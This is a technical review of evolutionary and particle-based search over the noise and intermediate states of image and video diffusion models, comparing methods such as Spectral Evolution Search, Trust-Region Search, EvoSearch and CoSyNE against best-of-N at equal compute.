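An image model's noise has tens of thousands of coordinates, but most searches have the compute to generate only a few hundred images. With so few scores, an evolution strategy can barely estimate which direction raises the reward. Two methods from 2026 address this problem. Spectral Evolution Search changes only the small part of the noise that most influences the image. Trust-Region Search changes all of the noise, but it searches around several good noise vectors at once and adjusts how far it moves from each.

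### Splitting the noise by frequency

We can split image noise into frequencies. Low frequencies are broad variations, such as slightly higher values on the left than on the right. High frequencies are differences between neighbouring points. In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) added perturbations of equal size to the starting noise at different frequencies. The low-frequency perturbations rearranged the image, while the high-frequency ones made hardly any visible difference.

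Their method separates the frequencies with a wavelet transform. The transform replaces each 2-by-2 block of noise values a, b, c, d with one low-frequency number, (a + b + c + d)/2, and three numbers that describe the differences within the block. It then repeats this on the grid of low-frequency numbers. After four levels, each remaining low-frequency number is the sum of a 16-by-16 block of noise values, divided by 16.

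SDXL's noise has four channels of 128 by 128 values, so four levels leave an 8-by-8 grid in each channel. This reduces the search from 65,536 numbers to 256. In effect, the search controls only the average noise level in each of 64 squares of the image, separately for each channel. The 256 numbers are still independent standard normal variables, so the search can start from ordinary Gaussian draws.

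Freezing the other 65,280 numbers also keeps the noise close to the Gaussian shell, because they account for almost all of the noise vector's length. Even if the search doubled the length of the low-frequency part from 16 to 32, the length of the whole vector would grow only from 256 to 257.5.

### The search

Spectral Evolution Search runs the cross-entropy method on the low frequencies:

1. Draw one ordinary noise vector, split it by frequency, and freeze its high frequencies.
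2. Draw 10 low-frequency vectors from a Gaussian, which starts with mean 0 and variance 1 in each coordinate.
3. Combine each with the frozen high frequencies, generate an image and score it.
4. Keep the best 5 vectors from the new candidates and the previous elite together.
5. Set the Gaussian's mean and variances to those of the elite, and go back to step 2.
6. When the budget runs out, draw one last vector from the Gaussian and return its image.

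Step 5 also blends in the old mean and variance, which should stop the Gaussian from narrowing too early. But their default weight is 0.00001, so the blending has practically no effect.

Step 6 is unusual, since most searches return the best image they have scored. Returning the last draw instead makes little difference if the Gaussian has become very narrow, but if it is still wide, that draw can be worse than an image the search has already found.

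### Why low frequencies have more influence

Ye and colleagues derive a formula for how much of a small change in the starting noise remains in the output. They consider generators that follow a path x_t = α(t)x₁ + σ(t)x₀ from noise x₀ to data x₁, where α rises from 0 to 1 and σ falls from 1 to 0.

Let P(ω) be the power of the data at frequency ω, which is the average squared size of the data's component at that frequency. Gaussian noise has power 1 at every frequency. Partway along the path, the data contributes power α²P(ω) and the noise contributes σ². These contributions are equal at the time t_ω when σ/α = √P(ω).

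Before t_ω, this frequency is mostly noise. The network removes it, and a change in it shrinks in proportion to σ. After t_ω, the network treats the frequency as part of the image, and the change grows in proportion to α. The total effect is

G(ω) ≈ [σ(t_ω)/σ(0)] · [α(1)/α(t_ω)] = √P(ω)

Images have more power at low frequencies. If P(ω) is proportional to ω^(−β), then G(ω) is proportional to ω^(−β/2). Ye and colleagues measured β ≈ 1.29 for SDXL's compressed images, compared with about 2 for ordinary photographs. In SDXL, a change at ten times the frequency therefore has about 4.4 times less effect.

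The decline is fairly gentle, but there are far more high-frequency coordinates than low-frequency ones. On average, a random step in SDXL's noise spreads its squared length evenly over all the coordinates, so 255/256 of it falls on the ones that Spectral Evolution Search freezes.

The derivation makes four approximations:

- The change is small enough for the generator to respond linearly.
- Each frequency evolves independently of the others.
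- The network acts as an ideal linear filter, which keeps a frequency to the extent that its signal exceeds its noise.
- The switch from shrinking to growing happens suddenly at t_ω.

Assuming a sudden switch does no harm, because a gradual one gives the same √P(ω) under the other three assumptions. The first two assumptions are more doubtful. The search redraws the entire low-frequency part in its first round, which is not a small change, and frequencies interact in real images because the broad layout determines where the edges and textures go. The formula also describes changes in the output rather than in the reward, and some rewards may be very sensitive to fine texture.

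Measurements support the general pattern. Ye and colleagues divided SDXL's noise into eight frequency bands and found that, averaged over 100 prompts, the effect of a perturbation fell steadily with frequency, roughly following a power law. *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) reports that low-frequency structure settles early in sampling and fine detail appears only at the end, which fits the timing in the derivation. *It's Never Too Late* (2026) examines a different method, which optimises the noise to make images more varied. The method could change any frequency but changed the lowest third noticeably more than the rest.

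### Results at 200 reward evaluations

Ye and colleagues ran SDXL on the DrawBench prompts and FLUX.1-dev on 200 prompts from Pick-a-Pic, a collection of real users' requests. They averaged the results over five random seeds.

| Generator | Reward | No search | Best-of-N | Zero-order | Spectral Evolution Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | Aesthetic score | 5.22 | 6.35 | 6.21 | 6.55 |
| SDXL | ImageReward | −0.14 | 1.54 | 1.31 | 1.62 |
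| SDXL | CLIP score (×100) | 32.07 | 43.30 | 41.30 | 43.53 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Aesthetic score | 6.19 | 6.80 | 6.57 | 7.03 |
| FLUX.1-dev | ImageReward | 1.02 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.79 |

If aesthetic scores on SDXL were normally distributed, best-of-N would need about 1,000 draws to reach 6.55, five times as many as Spectral Evolution Search used. The lead on CLIP score is smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, so it means little. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a particle method scored slightly higher on aesthetics, 6.19 compared with 6.11.

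Ye and colleagues also extended the SDXL aesthetic runs to 1,000 evaluations. Best-of-N levelled off after about 200, while Spectral Evolution Search kept improving throughout. Order statistics predict this flattening, since going from 200 to 1,000 draws raises the expected best score by only about half a standard deviation, or 0.2 points here.

The method also improved models already fine-tuned on human preferences. One was a version of SDXL fine-tuned with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on pairs of images in which people preferred one to the other. Search raised its aesthetic score from 5.59 to 6.40 and its ImageReward from 0.77 to 1.61. Search on ordinary SDXL reached 6.55 and 1.62, so fine-tuning seems to have added little when combined with search.

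Simple random search also helps fine-tuned models. Ma and colleagues used it to raise the PickScore of a DPO-tuned SDXL from 22.54 to 23.54, with the equivalent of generating only 32 images per prompt. The gains on tuned models are therefore evidence for search in general, not evolution in particular.

All the rewards in the main comparison come from differentiable networks, which the search treats as black boxes. Ye and colleagues also tried a reward with no usable gradient. A vision-language model graded images out of 10 in the role of a photographer, artist, researcher or designer. Searching with the researcher role produced images with cleaner backgrounds, and searching with the photographer role produced stronger light and shadow. They show example images for these results but don't compare them with best-of-N.

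### Is it the subspace or the evolution?

An ablation on SDXL, again with the aesthetic score and 200 evaluations, helps separate the effect of searching fewer dimensions from that of adapting the step size. The ablation does not include best-of-N, so the table adds that result from the main comparison.

| Search method | All frequencies | Low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 6.35 (main comparison) | 6.28 |
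| Cross-entropy method | 5.96 | 6.49 |

Restricting random search to the low frequencies did not improve the score and, if anything, lowered it slightly. But the search kept about 94% of the gain that best-of-N gets from redrawing every dimension, even though it redrew only 0.4% of them. The low frequencies therefore seem to contain most of the variation that matters to this reward.

The cross-entropy method's performance depends heavily on which subspace it searches. Over all frequencies it scored 5.96, much worse than best-of-N. We would expect about 5.85 from the best of 10 random images, so the other 190 evaluations added almost nothing. In the low-frequency subspace it beat random draws by 0.21.

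The likely reason is that the estimated search direction is more accurate in fewer dimensions. With 10 candidates, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is at most about 0.19 in 256 dimensions and 0.01 in 65,536. Five elite vectors are also far too few to estimate 65,536 variances.

Reducing the number of dimensions is not enough by itself. In a random subspace of the same size, the cross-entropy method reached only 5.66. All the candidates there share almost the same noise, including its low frequencies, so the images probably differ very little. The number of low-frequency coordinates mattered less:

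| Wavelet levels | Numbers to search on SDXL | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,096 | 6.38 |
| 4 | 256 | 6.49 |
| 6 | 16 | 6.29 |

Even 16 numbers were enough to come close to best-of-N.

Small differences between these experiments are not reliable. The default method scored 6.49 in the ablation but 6.55 in the main comparison, and SDXL without search scored 5.22 in the main comparison but 5.48 in the experiment on fine-tuned models. The difference of 0.07 between the two random searches could easily be noise. The drop from 6.49 to 5.96 is much larger and occurred within one experiment.

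That drop comes from one algorithm with a very small elite, and it doesn't mean that evolution over the full noise fails in general. CoSyNE and Trust-Region Search both beat random search when searching all 16,384 noise coordinates of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Trust-Region Search

Schweiger and colleagues adapted Trust-Region Search from TuRBO, an algorithm for optimising expensive black-box functions. TuRBO fits a statistical model that predicts which candidates will score well. Schweiger and colleagues dropped this model because its predictions did not help in noise space. On image models, with a budget of 400 reward evaluations, their search works like this:

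1. Warm up by scoring 80 ordinary noise vectors, and make the best 15 the centres of 15 regions. Each region is a cube with sides of length 0.8.
2. Generate 20 candidates, divided among the regions. Each candidate is its region's centre plus a random perturbation within the cube.
3. Apply a random mask to each perturbation. The algorithm picks a probability p between 0.1 and 0.9, changes each coordinate with probability p, and leaves the others as they were.
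4. Score all 20 candidates as one batch.
5. After three successes in a row, multiply a region's side length by 1.5. After three failures in a row, divide it by 1.5. A success is a candidate that beats the region's best score so far.
6. Move the centres to the best 15 vectors found so far anywhere, and go back to step 2.

The first perturbations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 are about 9 to 28 units long, depending on the mask. Zero-order search took steps of about 13 units in the same experiments. As the cubes grow and shrink, the perturbations can range from less than 1 unit to almost 50.

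The masks allow larger changes to individual coordinates. Without a mask, images began to look noisy at side lengths above about 1.6, but they stayed coherent up to 6.4 when the mask changed only 5% of the coordinates. The algorithm therefore uses sparser masks in larger regions. The masks may help simply by limiting the total change, since altering 5% of the coordinates at length 6.4 adds about as much variance to the noise as altering all of them at length 1.6.

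Step 6 gradually turns a broad search into a local one. At first the centres are unrelated, but the descendants of the best vectors soon replace the weaker ones. TuRBO keeps its regions separate, but Schweiger and colleagues got lower rewards when they tried this.

### Results against CMA-ES and simpler searches

Schweiger and colleagues compared Trust-Region Search with best-of-N, zero-order search and diagonal CMA-ES. The image searches used 400 reward evaluations per prompt, and the protein searches used 160 per protein. The molecule column shows the average distance from the target values of three chemical properties, so lower is better.

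| Method | SD1.5, ImageReward | SDXL-Lightning, ImageReward | Molecules, error | Proteins, 50 residues | Proteins, 100 residues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | −0.16 | 0.50 | 1.21 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Best-of-N | 1.44 | 1.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Zero-order | 1.50 | 1.59 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 1.56 | 1.67 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Trust-Region Search, fixed side length | 1.60 | 1.64 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
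| Trust-Region Search | 1.62 | 1.66 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Trust-Region Search was best on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but CMA-ES was slightly ahead on SDXL-Lightning with both ImageReward (by 0.01) and HPSv2 (0.344 compared with 0.340). The ImageReward difference is best treated as a tie. The paper nonetheless describes Trust-Region Search as consistently better than all the alternatives.

CMA-ES probably did well on images partly because of how it started. Its search distribution had mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its samples were only a fifth of the normal length, but Schweiger and colleagues rescale every candidate to the normal length, which makes it practically an ordinary noise vector. The first round was therefore almost the same as best-of-20, and the search became local only as the mean moved away from zero. Jajal and colleagues instead started SNES and PGPE in a small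 region around one random vector. After 15 rounds, neither beat random search on ImageReward with the DrawBench prompts, although SNES did with the Open Image Preferences prompts (1.57 compared with 1.49 on Stable Diffusion 1.5).

CMA-ES did no better than random search on molecules, which is surprising because EquiFM's noise has only 291 dimensions, and an evolution strategy should find good directions much more easily in a space that small. Schweiger and colleagues suggest that it needed different settings. Another possible cause is that EquiFM treats atoms as interchangeable, so reordering them in the noise gives the same molecule. CMA-ES averages its best candidates, and an average of two good vectors with the atoms in different orders may be useless. Trust-Region Search would avoid this problem because it never averages vectors. This explanation would also fit CMA-ES's good results on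 proteins, where the order of residues is fixed.

All the protein searches averaged rewards well above 0.135, the usual threshold for a designable protein. The averages therefore do not show how many more proteins passed the threshold with Trust-Region Search than with best-of-N.

Adapting the side length helped only a little. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the search reached 1.60 with a fixed length and 1.62 with adaptation, so most of its lead over zero-order search came from the warm-up, the multiple centres and the masks. This is unsurprising because each region tests only about 21 candidates over the whole search and can change size at most about seven times. Adaptation may be more useful for making up for a bad initial length. On 55 prompts, starting lengths of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0 all gave average rewards between 1.62 and 1.69.

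Trust-Region Search also depends on a deterministic sampler. When the sampler added fresh noise at every step, Trust-Region Search's lead over best-of-N shrank to 0.07 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and disappeared on proteins, where both methods reached a designability of 0.66. Best-of-N with fresh noise produced proteins that were as designable as those from Trust-Region Search without it, but less varied. Schweiger and colleagues suspect that the noise added over 400 steps outweighs the effect of the starting vector.

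### Why zero-order search sometimes loses to best-of-N

Zero-order search beat best-of-N in every column of the table above, but it did worse than best-of-N in the experiments by Ye and colleagues and by Ma and colleagues. The table compares their settings, with ImageReward as the reward.

| Study | Generator | Rounds × candidates | Starting point | Best-of-N | Zero-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
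| Ma and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | 48 × 2 | One random vector | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| Ye and colleagues | FLUX.1-dev | 20 × 10 | One random vector | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| Ye and colleagues | SDXL | 20 × 10 | One random vector | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| Schweiger and colleagues | SD1.5 | 20 × 20 | Best of 20 random vectors | 1.44 | 1.50 |
| Schweiger and colleagues | SDXL-Lightning | 20 × 20 | Best of 20 random vectors | 1.54 | 1.59 |

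The starting point is the most likely explanation. Zero-order search as Ma and colleagues defined it begins at a single random vector, but Schweiger and colleagues begin at the best vector in the first batch, whose reward is about 1.9 standard deviations above average if rewards are normally distributed. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this raises the starting ImageReward by roughly one point and uses 5% of the budget. A local search that stays near its starting point will keep much of this advantage.

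The choice of generator can't explain the whole conflict, because Ye and colleagues and Schweiger and colleagues both tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on DrawBench with HPSv2. Zero-order search lost in Ye and colleagues' test, with 0.295 against 0.299, and won in Schweiger and colleagues' test, with 0.313 against 0.302.

Other evidence suggests that a broad start helps. Trust-Region Search did best when its warm-up took 10% to 20% of the budget, and did worse when the warm-up was very short. Klein's hill climbing, which beat best-of-N, also began with nearly independent draws and only later took small steps.

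Jajal and colleagues found a similar advantage for zero-order search on Stable Diffusion 1.5 (1.46 against 1.41), using 15 rounds of 16 candidates. But the two methods tied at 1.67 on a fast version of the image model PixArt-α, so the generator probably matters too. The studies also differ in their budgets and may differ in their step sizes. Running zero-order search from both kinds of starting point, with everything else fixed, would show how much of the conflict is due to the starting point.

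## Evolving partly denoised states

A search can work on partly denoised states as well as the starting noise. It can copy promising states, drop poor ones, or add a little noise to states to vary them. This can take less computation than starting over. With a 50-step sampler, finishing an image from a state saved after 40 steps takes 10 network evaluations instead of 50. But searching from a late state produces less varied outputs, because the layout has largely settled and mostly the details can still change.

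### Particle methods

Particle methods denoise several samples side by side and call each one a particle. Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) developed a general version, Feynman-Kac steering, in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*:

1. Draw k noise vectors and start denoising them, with a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step.
2. At chosen steps, estimate the reward that each particle will end up with.
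3. Give each particle a weight based on this estimate, and draw k new particles from the old ones in proportion to the weights. Good particles tend to appear several times and poor ones tend to disappear.
4. Continue denoising. The copies drift apart because each receives different noise.

A common choice of weight is exp((r_now − r_before)/α), where r_now is the current reward estimate and r_before is the estimate from the previous round, or zero in the first round. When we multiply the weights along a particle's path, everything cancels except exp(R(x)/α), where R(x) is the final reward. This factor turns the model's distribution into the reweighted distribution p*, so with enough particles the outputs approximately follow p*.

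Suppose four particles have first estimates of 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.5, and α = 0.5. Their shares of the weight are 62%, 23%, 12% and 3%. On average the first particle gets about 2.5 of the four places, and the last disappears 88% of the time.

Repeated selection can reach outputs that the model rarely produces. Singhal and colleagues steered a text diffusion model towards toxic language, which can help researchers test safety filters. With eight particles, the share of toxic outputs rose from 0.3% to 64.7%, whereas eight independent samples would include a toxic one about 2% of the time.

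SVDD (soft value-based decoding in diffusion models) selects more aggressively. As Singhal and colleagues describe it, SVDD generates several possible next states at each step, keeps the one with the highest estimated reward, and continues from copies of it. The final images therefore share most of their denoising path and look very similar.

Particle methods resample but do not mutate. Every particle descends from one of the k original noise vectors, and after a few rounds they may all descend from the same one. New variation comes only from the sampler's noise, so these methods need a stochastic sampler. With a deterministic sampler, copies of a state would all produce the same image.

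### Judging a noisy state

A reward network is designed to score finished images, and a half-denoised image looks like static. Particle methods therefore often score a prediction of the clean image, which can be computed from the generator's output at every step without further denoising. Early in sampling, this prediction is blurry because it averages over many images that the state could still become. As a result, a particle method may drop a good particle because its prediction is poor.

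Demon estimates the reward more carefully. Yeh, Lee and Chen (2024) introduced it in *Training-free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons*. At each denoising step, it draws K candidate noise vectors z_k for that step and tries each one. It then runs a deterministic sampler from each resulting state to a finished image, which gives a reward R_k. Instead of picking a winner, Demon combines all the candidates into one vector,

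z* ∝ Σ tanh((R_k − R̄)/τ) · z_k

where R̄ is the mean reward and τ sets how quickly the weights level off. After rescaling z* to length √d, Demon uses it to take the actual step. Candidates with below-average rewards get negative weights, so the combination moves away from them. Demon is in effect an evolution strategy that makes one update to the noise of each step.

Even this estimate is poor early in sampling. Yeh and colleagues compared it with the average reward over many random completions of the same state. With a 20-step sampler, the standard deviation of the error fell from 0.40 near the start to 0.08 near the end. For comparison, the aesthetic scores of ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4 images had a standard deviation of 0.56.

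Given 18 minutes each, Demon reached an aesthetic score of 7.35 and best-of-N reached 6.32. With ImageReward the scores were 1.95 and 1.69. But Ye and colleagues found almost no advantage for Demon or the particle methods when they gave every method 200 reward evaluations on SDXL and scored only finished images:

| Method | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 6.35 | 1.54 | 23.77 |
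| Particle resampling | 6.36 | 1.40 | 23.59 |
| SVDD | 6.23 | 1.38 | 23.30 |
| Demon | 6.34 | 1.48 | 23.82 |

Different evaluation budgets probably explain much of the conflicting results for Demon. Ye and colleagues spread 200 evaluations over 50 steps, which leaves four candidates per step, and four candidates give a very inaccurate direction in so many dimensions. Yeh and colleagues usually used 16 per step, so even a 32-step run took about 500 evaluations.

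### EvoSearch

EvoSearch, the method of He and colleagues, adds mutation. The user chooses the timesteps at which to evolve and a population size for each round. In one of their settings for Stable Diffusion 2.1, evolution happens with 50 and with 40 steps remaining, and the population sizes are 60, 40 and 50:

1. Draw 60 noise vectors, generate a finished image from each and score it. Save each sample's state when 40 steps remain.
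2. Copy the few best noise vectors unchanged as the elite. Choose the other parents by tournament and apply the variance-preserving mutation, with b = 0.3. This gives 40 new noise vectors.
3. Generate and score 40 finished images, again saving the states with 40 steps remaining.
4. Pool the 100 saved states, each with the reward of the image it led to. Choose 50 by the same rules and mutate all but the elite.
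5. Finish these 50 states, which takes 40 steps each.

The total is 60 × 50 + 40 × 50 + 50 × 40 = 7,000 network evaluations. The search produces 150 images with the number of evaluations needed to generate 140 from start to finish. The saving is small because the states are saved so early. If they had only 10 steps remaining, the last round would take 500 network evaluations instead of 2,000. The number of reward evaluations is the same either way, so saved states help little when computing the reward takes most of the time.

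The mutation in step 4 uses a different formula:

x′ = x + σ_t · ε

Here ε is fresh Gaussian noise and σ_t is the amount of noise the sampler adds at that point. The variance-preserving formula would be wrong because it would shrink the partly denoised state, fading the partial image it already contains. With DDIM, σ_t is zero when η = 0, so this mutation also needs a stochastic sampler.

It is unclear how much the second mutation contributes. The noise added by the sampler already makes copies of a state drift apart, and the mutation adds only about one more step's worth of noise. In their ablations, He and colleagues varied the population sizes and timesteps but did not remove the mutation. The number of initial noise vectors mattered most, and starting with too few lowered the reward considerably. This fits the other evidence that starting with many candidates helps.

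EvoSearch scores only finished outputs, which avoids scoring blurry predictions. But it scores each state by a single image, so when the sampler is stochastic, a mediocre state can produce a good image by luck and be kept as an elite.

### Making a flow model stochastic

FLUX and most current video generators are flow models, which normally sample deterministically. He and colleagues convert them so that copies of a state can diverge. If u is the velocity that the network predicts and time runs from noise to data, the new sampler follows

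dx = (u + (σ²/2) · ∇log p_t(x)) dt + σ dw

The last term adds random noise, which by itself would spread the samples out too far. The gradient term pulls them back towards more probable states just enough to keep the distribution at every moment the same as before. For the straight-line paths described earlier, the gradient needs no new network, since it equals (t·u − x)/(1 − t). The distributions match exactly only with a perfect network and infinitely small steps. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) similarly adapts Feynman-Kac steering to flow models.

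### Are best-of-N and particle sampling special cases?

He and colleagues describe EvoSearch as a framework that contains both simpler methods, and write that it becomes best-of-N if evolution happens only at the starting noise. But in their pseudocode, the search still selects parents, mutates them and generates a second population under this setting, so it is a short genetic algorithm. It becomes best-of-N only if the search stops after the first population, or if b = 1 and there is no elite, which makes every child a fresh random draw.

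He and colleagues also write that EvoSearch becomes particle sampling if the initial noise search and the mutations are removed. The remaining algorithm does copy good states and drop poor ones, but it chooses them by tournament. Feynman-Kac steering chooses its weights so that the outputs approach p*, which tournaments do not ensure. They state p* as their target, but α, which determines how strongly p* favours high rewards, does not appear in their algorithm. EvoSearch is better understood as a way to maximise the reward while keeping some variety.

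### Rewards on images and videos

He and colleagues compared EvoSearch with best-of-N and Feynman-Kac steering on the DrawBench prompts, using ImageReward and CLIP score as rewards. EvoSearch scored highest at every budget on both Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX.1-dev. On FLUX, the other two methods levelled off after about 10,000 network evaluations, or 200 images, while EvoSearch kept improving.

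The video experiments used VideoReward, a learned score for visual quality, motion and match to the prompt. With the 1.3-billion-parameter version of the video model Wan, EvoSearch scored 32.8% higher than best-of-N and 14.1% higher than particle sampling. With HunyuanVideo, which has 13 billion parameters, it scored 23.6% and 20.6% higher, respectively.

These percentages are hard to interpret because VideoReward can be negative and its zero point is arbitrary. An increase from 0.10 to 0.13 is 30%, but if we added 1 to every score, the same improvement would be less than 3%.

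EvoSearch also raised the small Wan model's score to −0.15. A single video from the 14-billion-parameter version, which took the same time to generate, scored −1.24. This comparison favours the small model, because the search selected its videos by the same score used to evaluate them.

The human ratings are better evidence. Professional annotators compared videos for 200 prompts, and EvoSearch had a higher win rate than either baseline on visual quality, motion quality, match to the prompt and overall quality. He et al. also report that EvoSearch hurt scores less than the baselines did on most measures that the search did not use.

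### Searching only a few steps

Searching at only a few points along the path may be better. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) test this in *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion*. Their method, RTS, first improves the starting noise with an estimated gradient, much like an evolution strategy. It then records the path of one sample, projects it into three dimensions and finds the six steps where the projected path bends most sharply. At these steps, RTS modifies the states of four parallel samples, scores the images predicted from them and resamples.

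The table shows results for FLUX on the GenEval prompts. Each search used 1,000 network evaluations, enough for 20 complete images.

| Search | ImageReward |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.92 |
| Best-of-N | 1.32 |
| Feynman-Kac steering | 1.37 |
| RTS, starting noise only | 1.42 |
| RTS, starting noise and every later step | 1.41 |
| RTS, starting noise and six later steps | 1.47 |

RTS also did best at equal running time. After 150 seconds it reached 1.40, while best-of-N, zero-order search and Feynman-Kac steering were all between 1.28 and 1.30. Dai and colleagues did not compare it with EvoSearch.

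Choosing the steps helps mainly by avoiding the early ones. Searching at early steps gave 1.41, compared with 1.45 at middle steps and 1.47 at the sharpest bends, which are mostly in the middle. Dai and colleagues think early changes disrupt the image's layout. Another possible cause is that RTS scores predicted images, which are least reliable early on.

Searching intermediate states can also take fewer network evaluations than searching the starting noise. RTS reached 1.41 with 200 evaluations when searching only intermediate states, while searching only the starting noise took 800 to reach the same score. But searching only intermediate states improved little after that, reaching just 1.42 with 1,000 evaluations.

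### Scoring with a cheaper generator

A search can also save computation by generating candidates with a faster model and using the full model only for the final image. In Spectral Evolution Search, Ye and colleagues replaced SDXL's 50-step sampler during the search with a four-step latent consistency model, a network trained to jump from any point on the sampling path to its end. This cut search time by about 85%. For FLUX, they kept the same network but took 10 steps instead of 50, and the search still beat best-of-N and zero-order search with full 50-step scoring.

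This works only if the faster model ranks noise vectors in roughly the same order as the full model. Suppose the two models' rewards are normally distributed with correlation ρ. If we pick the best of N noise vectors with the faster model, the full model's image will on average score only ρ times as far above the mean as the true best of N. Using 85% less compute per candidate allows nearly seven times as many candidates. With the compute needed for best-of-200 on the full model, switching to the faster model gives a better result only if ρ is above about 0.83, because the extra candidates raise the expected best reward only slightly.

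Kim and Lee (2026) measured the agreement in *ProxySearch*. They used three image models (FLUX, SD3.5 and SDXL), each with a fast version trained from it. For each of 100 prompts, both versions generated images from the same 32 noise vectors, with the fast version taking one step. The agreement depended strongly on the reward. For simple image statistics such as brightness, the rank correlation reached 0.80. For CLIP score, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, it was never above 0.12, and it was still below 0.16 when the fast versions of FLUX and SD3.5 took four steps.

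With a correlation of 0.12, picking the best of 100 noise vectors would gain about 0.3 standard deviations, less than picking the better of two images from the full model.

This seems to contradict the success of Ye and colleagues, who assume that the rankings agree but give no correlations, probably because the stand-ins differ. The fast models that Kim and Lee tested were trained to make good images in few steps, but not necessarily the same image that the full model makes from the same noise. A consistency model, by contrast, is trained to reproduce the end of the original path, and running FLUX for 10 steps uses the original network. Anyone using a stand-in should therefore first check its rankings against the full model's on a few dozen noise vectors.

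ProxySearch, Kim and Lee's method, uses the fast model only to rank images by brightness and contrast, which it does well. The user specifies a target brightness and contrast as well as an ordinary reward. The fast model generates 64 one-step images, and the search keeps the eight noise vectors whose images come closest to the target. The full model then generates an image from each of these vectors, and the search returns the image with the highest reward.

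On FLUX, this brought the final image 21–23% closer to the target than choosing the highest-reward image from eight random ones, with no detectable loss of reward. It took 464 network evaluations instead of 400. In smaller tests on SD3.5 and SDXL, the GenEval score fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

The same approach could help with JPEG size, which is also an image statistic. In a smaller test on FLUX, the fast model's ranking of file sizes correlated at 0.46 with the full model's.

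## Measured against best-of-N at equal cost

An evolutionary search can beat best-of-N just by generating more images, so a fair test has to carefully count the compute each method uses. In the most direct comparison, Jajal and colleagues tested the genetic algorithm CoSyNE and two evolution strategies, SNES and PGPE, against best-of-N and zero-order search. They presented the study at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026.

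### Fifteen rounds

The main experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5, the 200 DrawBench prompts and four rewards. Each search had a population of 16 and ran for 15 rounds. In the table, "best" is the highest reward a method found for a prompt, and "median" is the middle reward in its best population, both averaged over the prompts.

| Method | ImageReward, best | ImageReward, median | CLIP score (×100), best | HPSv2, best | JPEG size, best (kB) |
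|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 1.41 | 0.38 | 37.1 | 0.301 | 66.9 |
| Zero-order | 1.46 | 0.97 | 37.6 | 0.304 | 53.3 |
| CoSyNE | 1.61 | 1.38 | 38.8 | 0.310 | 39.5 |
| SNES | 1.39 | 0.78 | 38.1 | 0.300 | 71.3 |
| PGPE | 1.26 | 0.92 | 37.1 | 0.299 | 88.3 |

CoSyNE did best on all four rewards. Both evolution strategies trailed best-of-N on ImageReward, HPSv2 and file size, and of the two, only SNES beat it on CLIP score. The paper states that evolutionary algorithms outperformed both simple searches on every reward, but in this table only CoSyNE did.

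Jajal and colleagues tested the differences from best-of-N with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods prompt by prompt. On ImageReward, SNES scored 0.02 lower than best-of-N, which could easily be due to chance, while PGPE scored 0.15 lower, a statistically significant difference.

The evolution strategies probably did badly because each starts its search around a single random noise vector, which is sometimes a bad one. On its worst prompt, PGPE's best image scored −1.17, compared with −0.57 for best-of-N and −0.09 for CoSyNE on their worst prompts.

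CoSyNE's lead was largest on file size. If the file sizes for a prompt were normally distributed, best-of-N would need more than 100,000 draws to reach 39.5 kB. This estimate is very rough because it depends on the far tail of the distribution. A smaller file is also not always a better image, since PGPE produced small files that were nearly blank.

On 60 of the longer Open Image Preferences prompts, the average ImageReward was 1.71 for CoSyNE, 1.56 for SNES, 1.53 for zero-order search, 1.49 for best-of-N and 1.42 for PGPE. SNES moved ahead of best-of-N on these prompts, while PGPE stayed behind. Another table in the paper reports results for the same runs that differ by up to 0.05, so gaps no larger than that mean little.

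### Did CoSyNE win by generating more images?

With its extra candidates, CoSyNE used 360 reward evaluations while best-of-N used 240. We can estimate how much best-of-N would have gained from another 120 draws. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a simple formula for the expected best of N normal draws, measured in standard deviations above the mean:

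e_N ≈ (0.2069 · ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴

This is 2.80 for 240 draws and 2.93 for 360, a difference of 0.13.

To convert that into ImageReward, we need to know how much the scores for one prompt typically vary. On the same generator and prompts, Schweiger and colleagues got an average of −0.16 for a single image and 1.44 for the best of 400. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 400 is on average 2.97 standard deviations above the mean, so one standard deviation is about 0.54. The extra 120 draws would then add about 0.07.

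The real gain is probably closer to 0.05 or less, because scores bunch together near 2. The best of 400 images in Schweiger and colleagues' study scored only 0.03 higher than the best of 240 in Jajal and colleagues' study.

CoSyNE would therefore still be about 0.15 ahead of best-of-360. Under the same normal approximation, best-of-N would need nearly 800 draws to reach 1.61, more than twice as many as CoSyNE used. The bunching near 2 would raise that number.

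The gain is similar to those of diagonal CMA-ES (0.12) and Trust-Region Search (0.18) in Schweiger and colleagues' study, where both had the same number of evaluations as best-of-N.

But using earlier scores doesn't guarantee a gain. Schweiger and colleagues also tested Fast Direct, which fits a statistical model to the rewards seen so far and uses it to adjust the noise at every sampling step. It reached 1.35 with 420 evaluations, less than best-of-N reached with 400.

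### Longer runs

Jajal and colleagues also ran the searches for 50 rounds on Open Image Preferences. CoSyNE had the best image at every point. SNES matched zero-order search at about 15 rounds and then passed it. PGPE took longer to catch up. According to the paper, it passed best-of-N sometime after round 10, but the results table shows it still behind at round 15. By round 50, all three evolutionary methods had passed both best-of-N and zero-order search.

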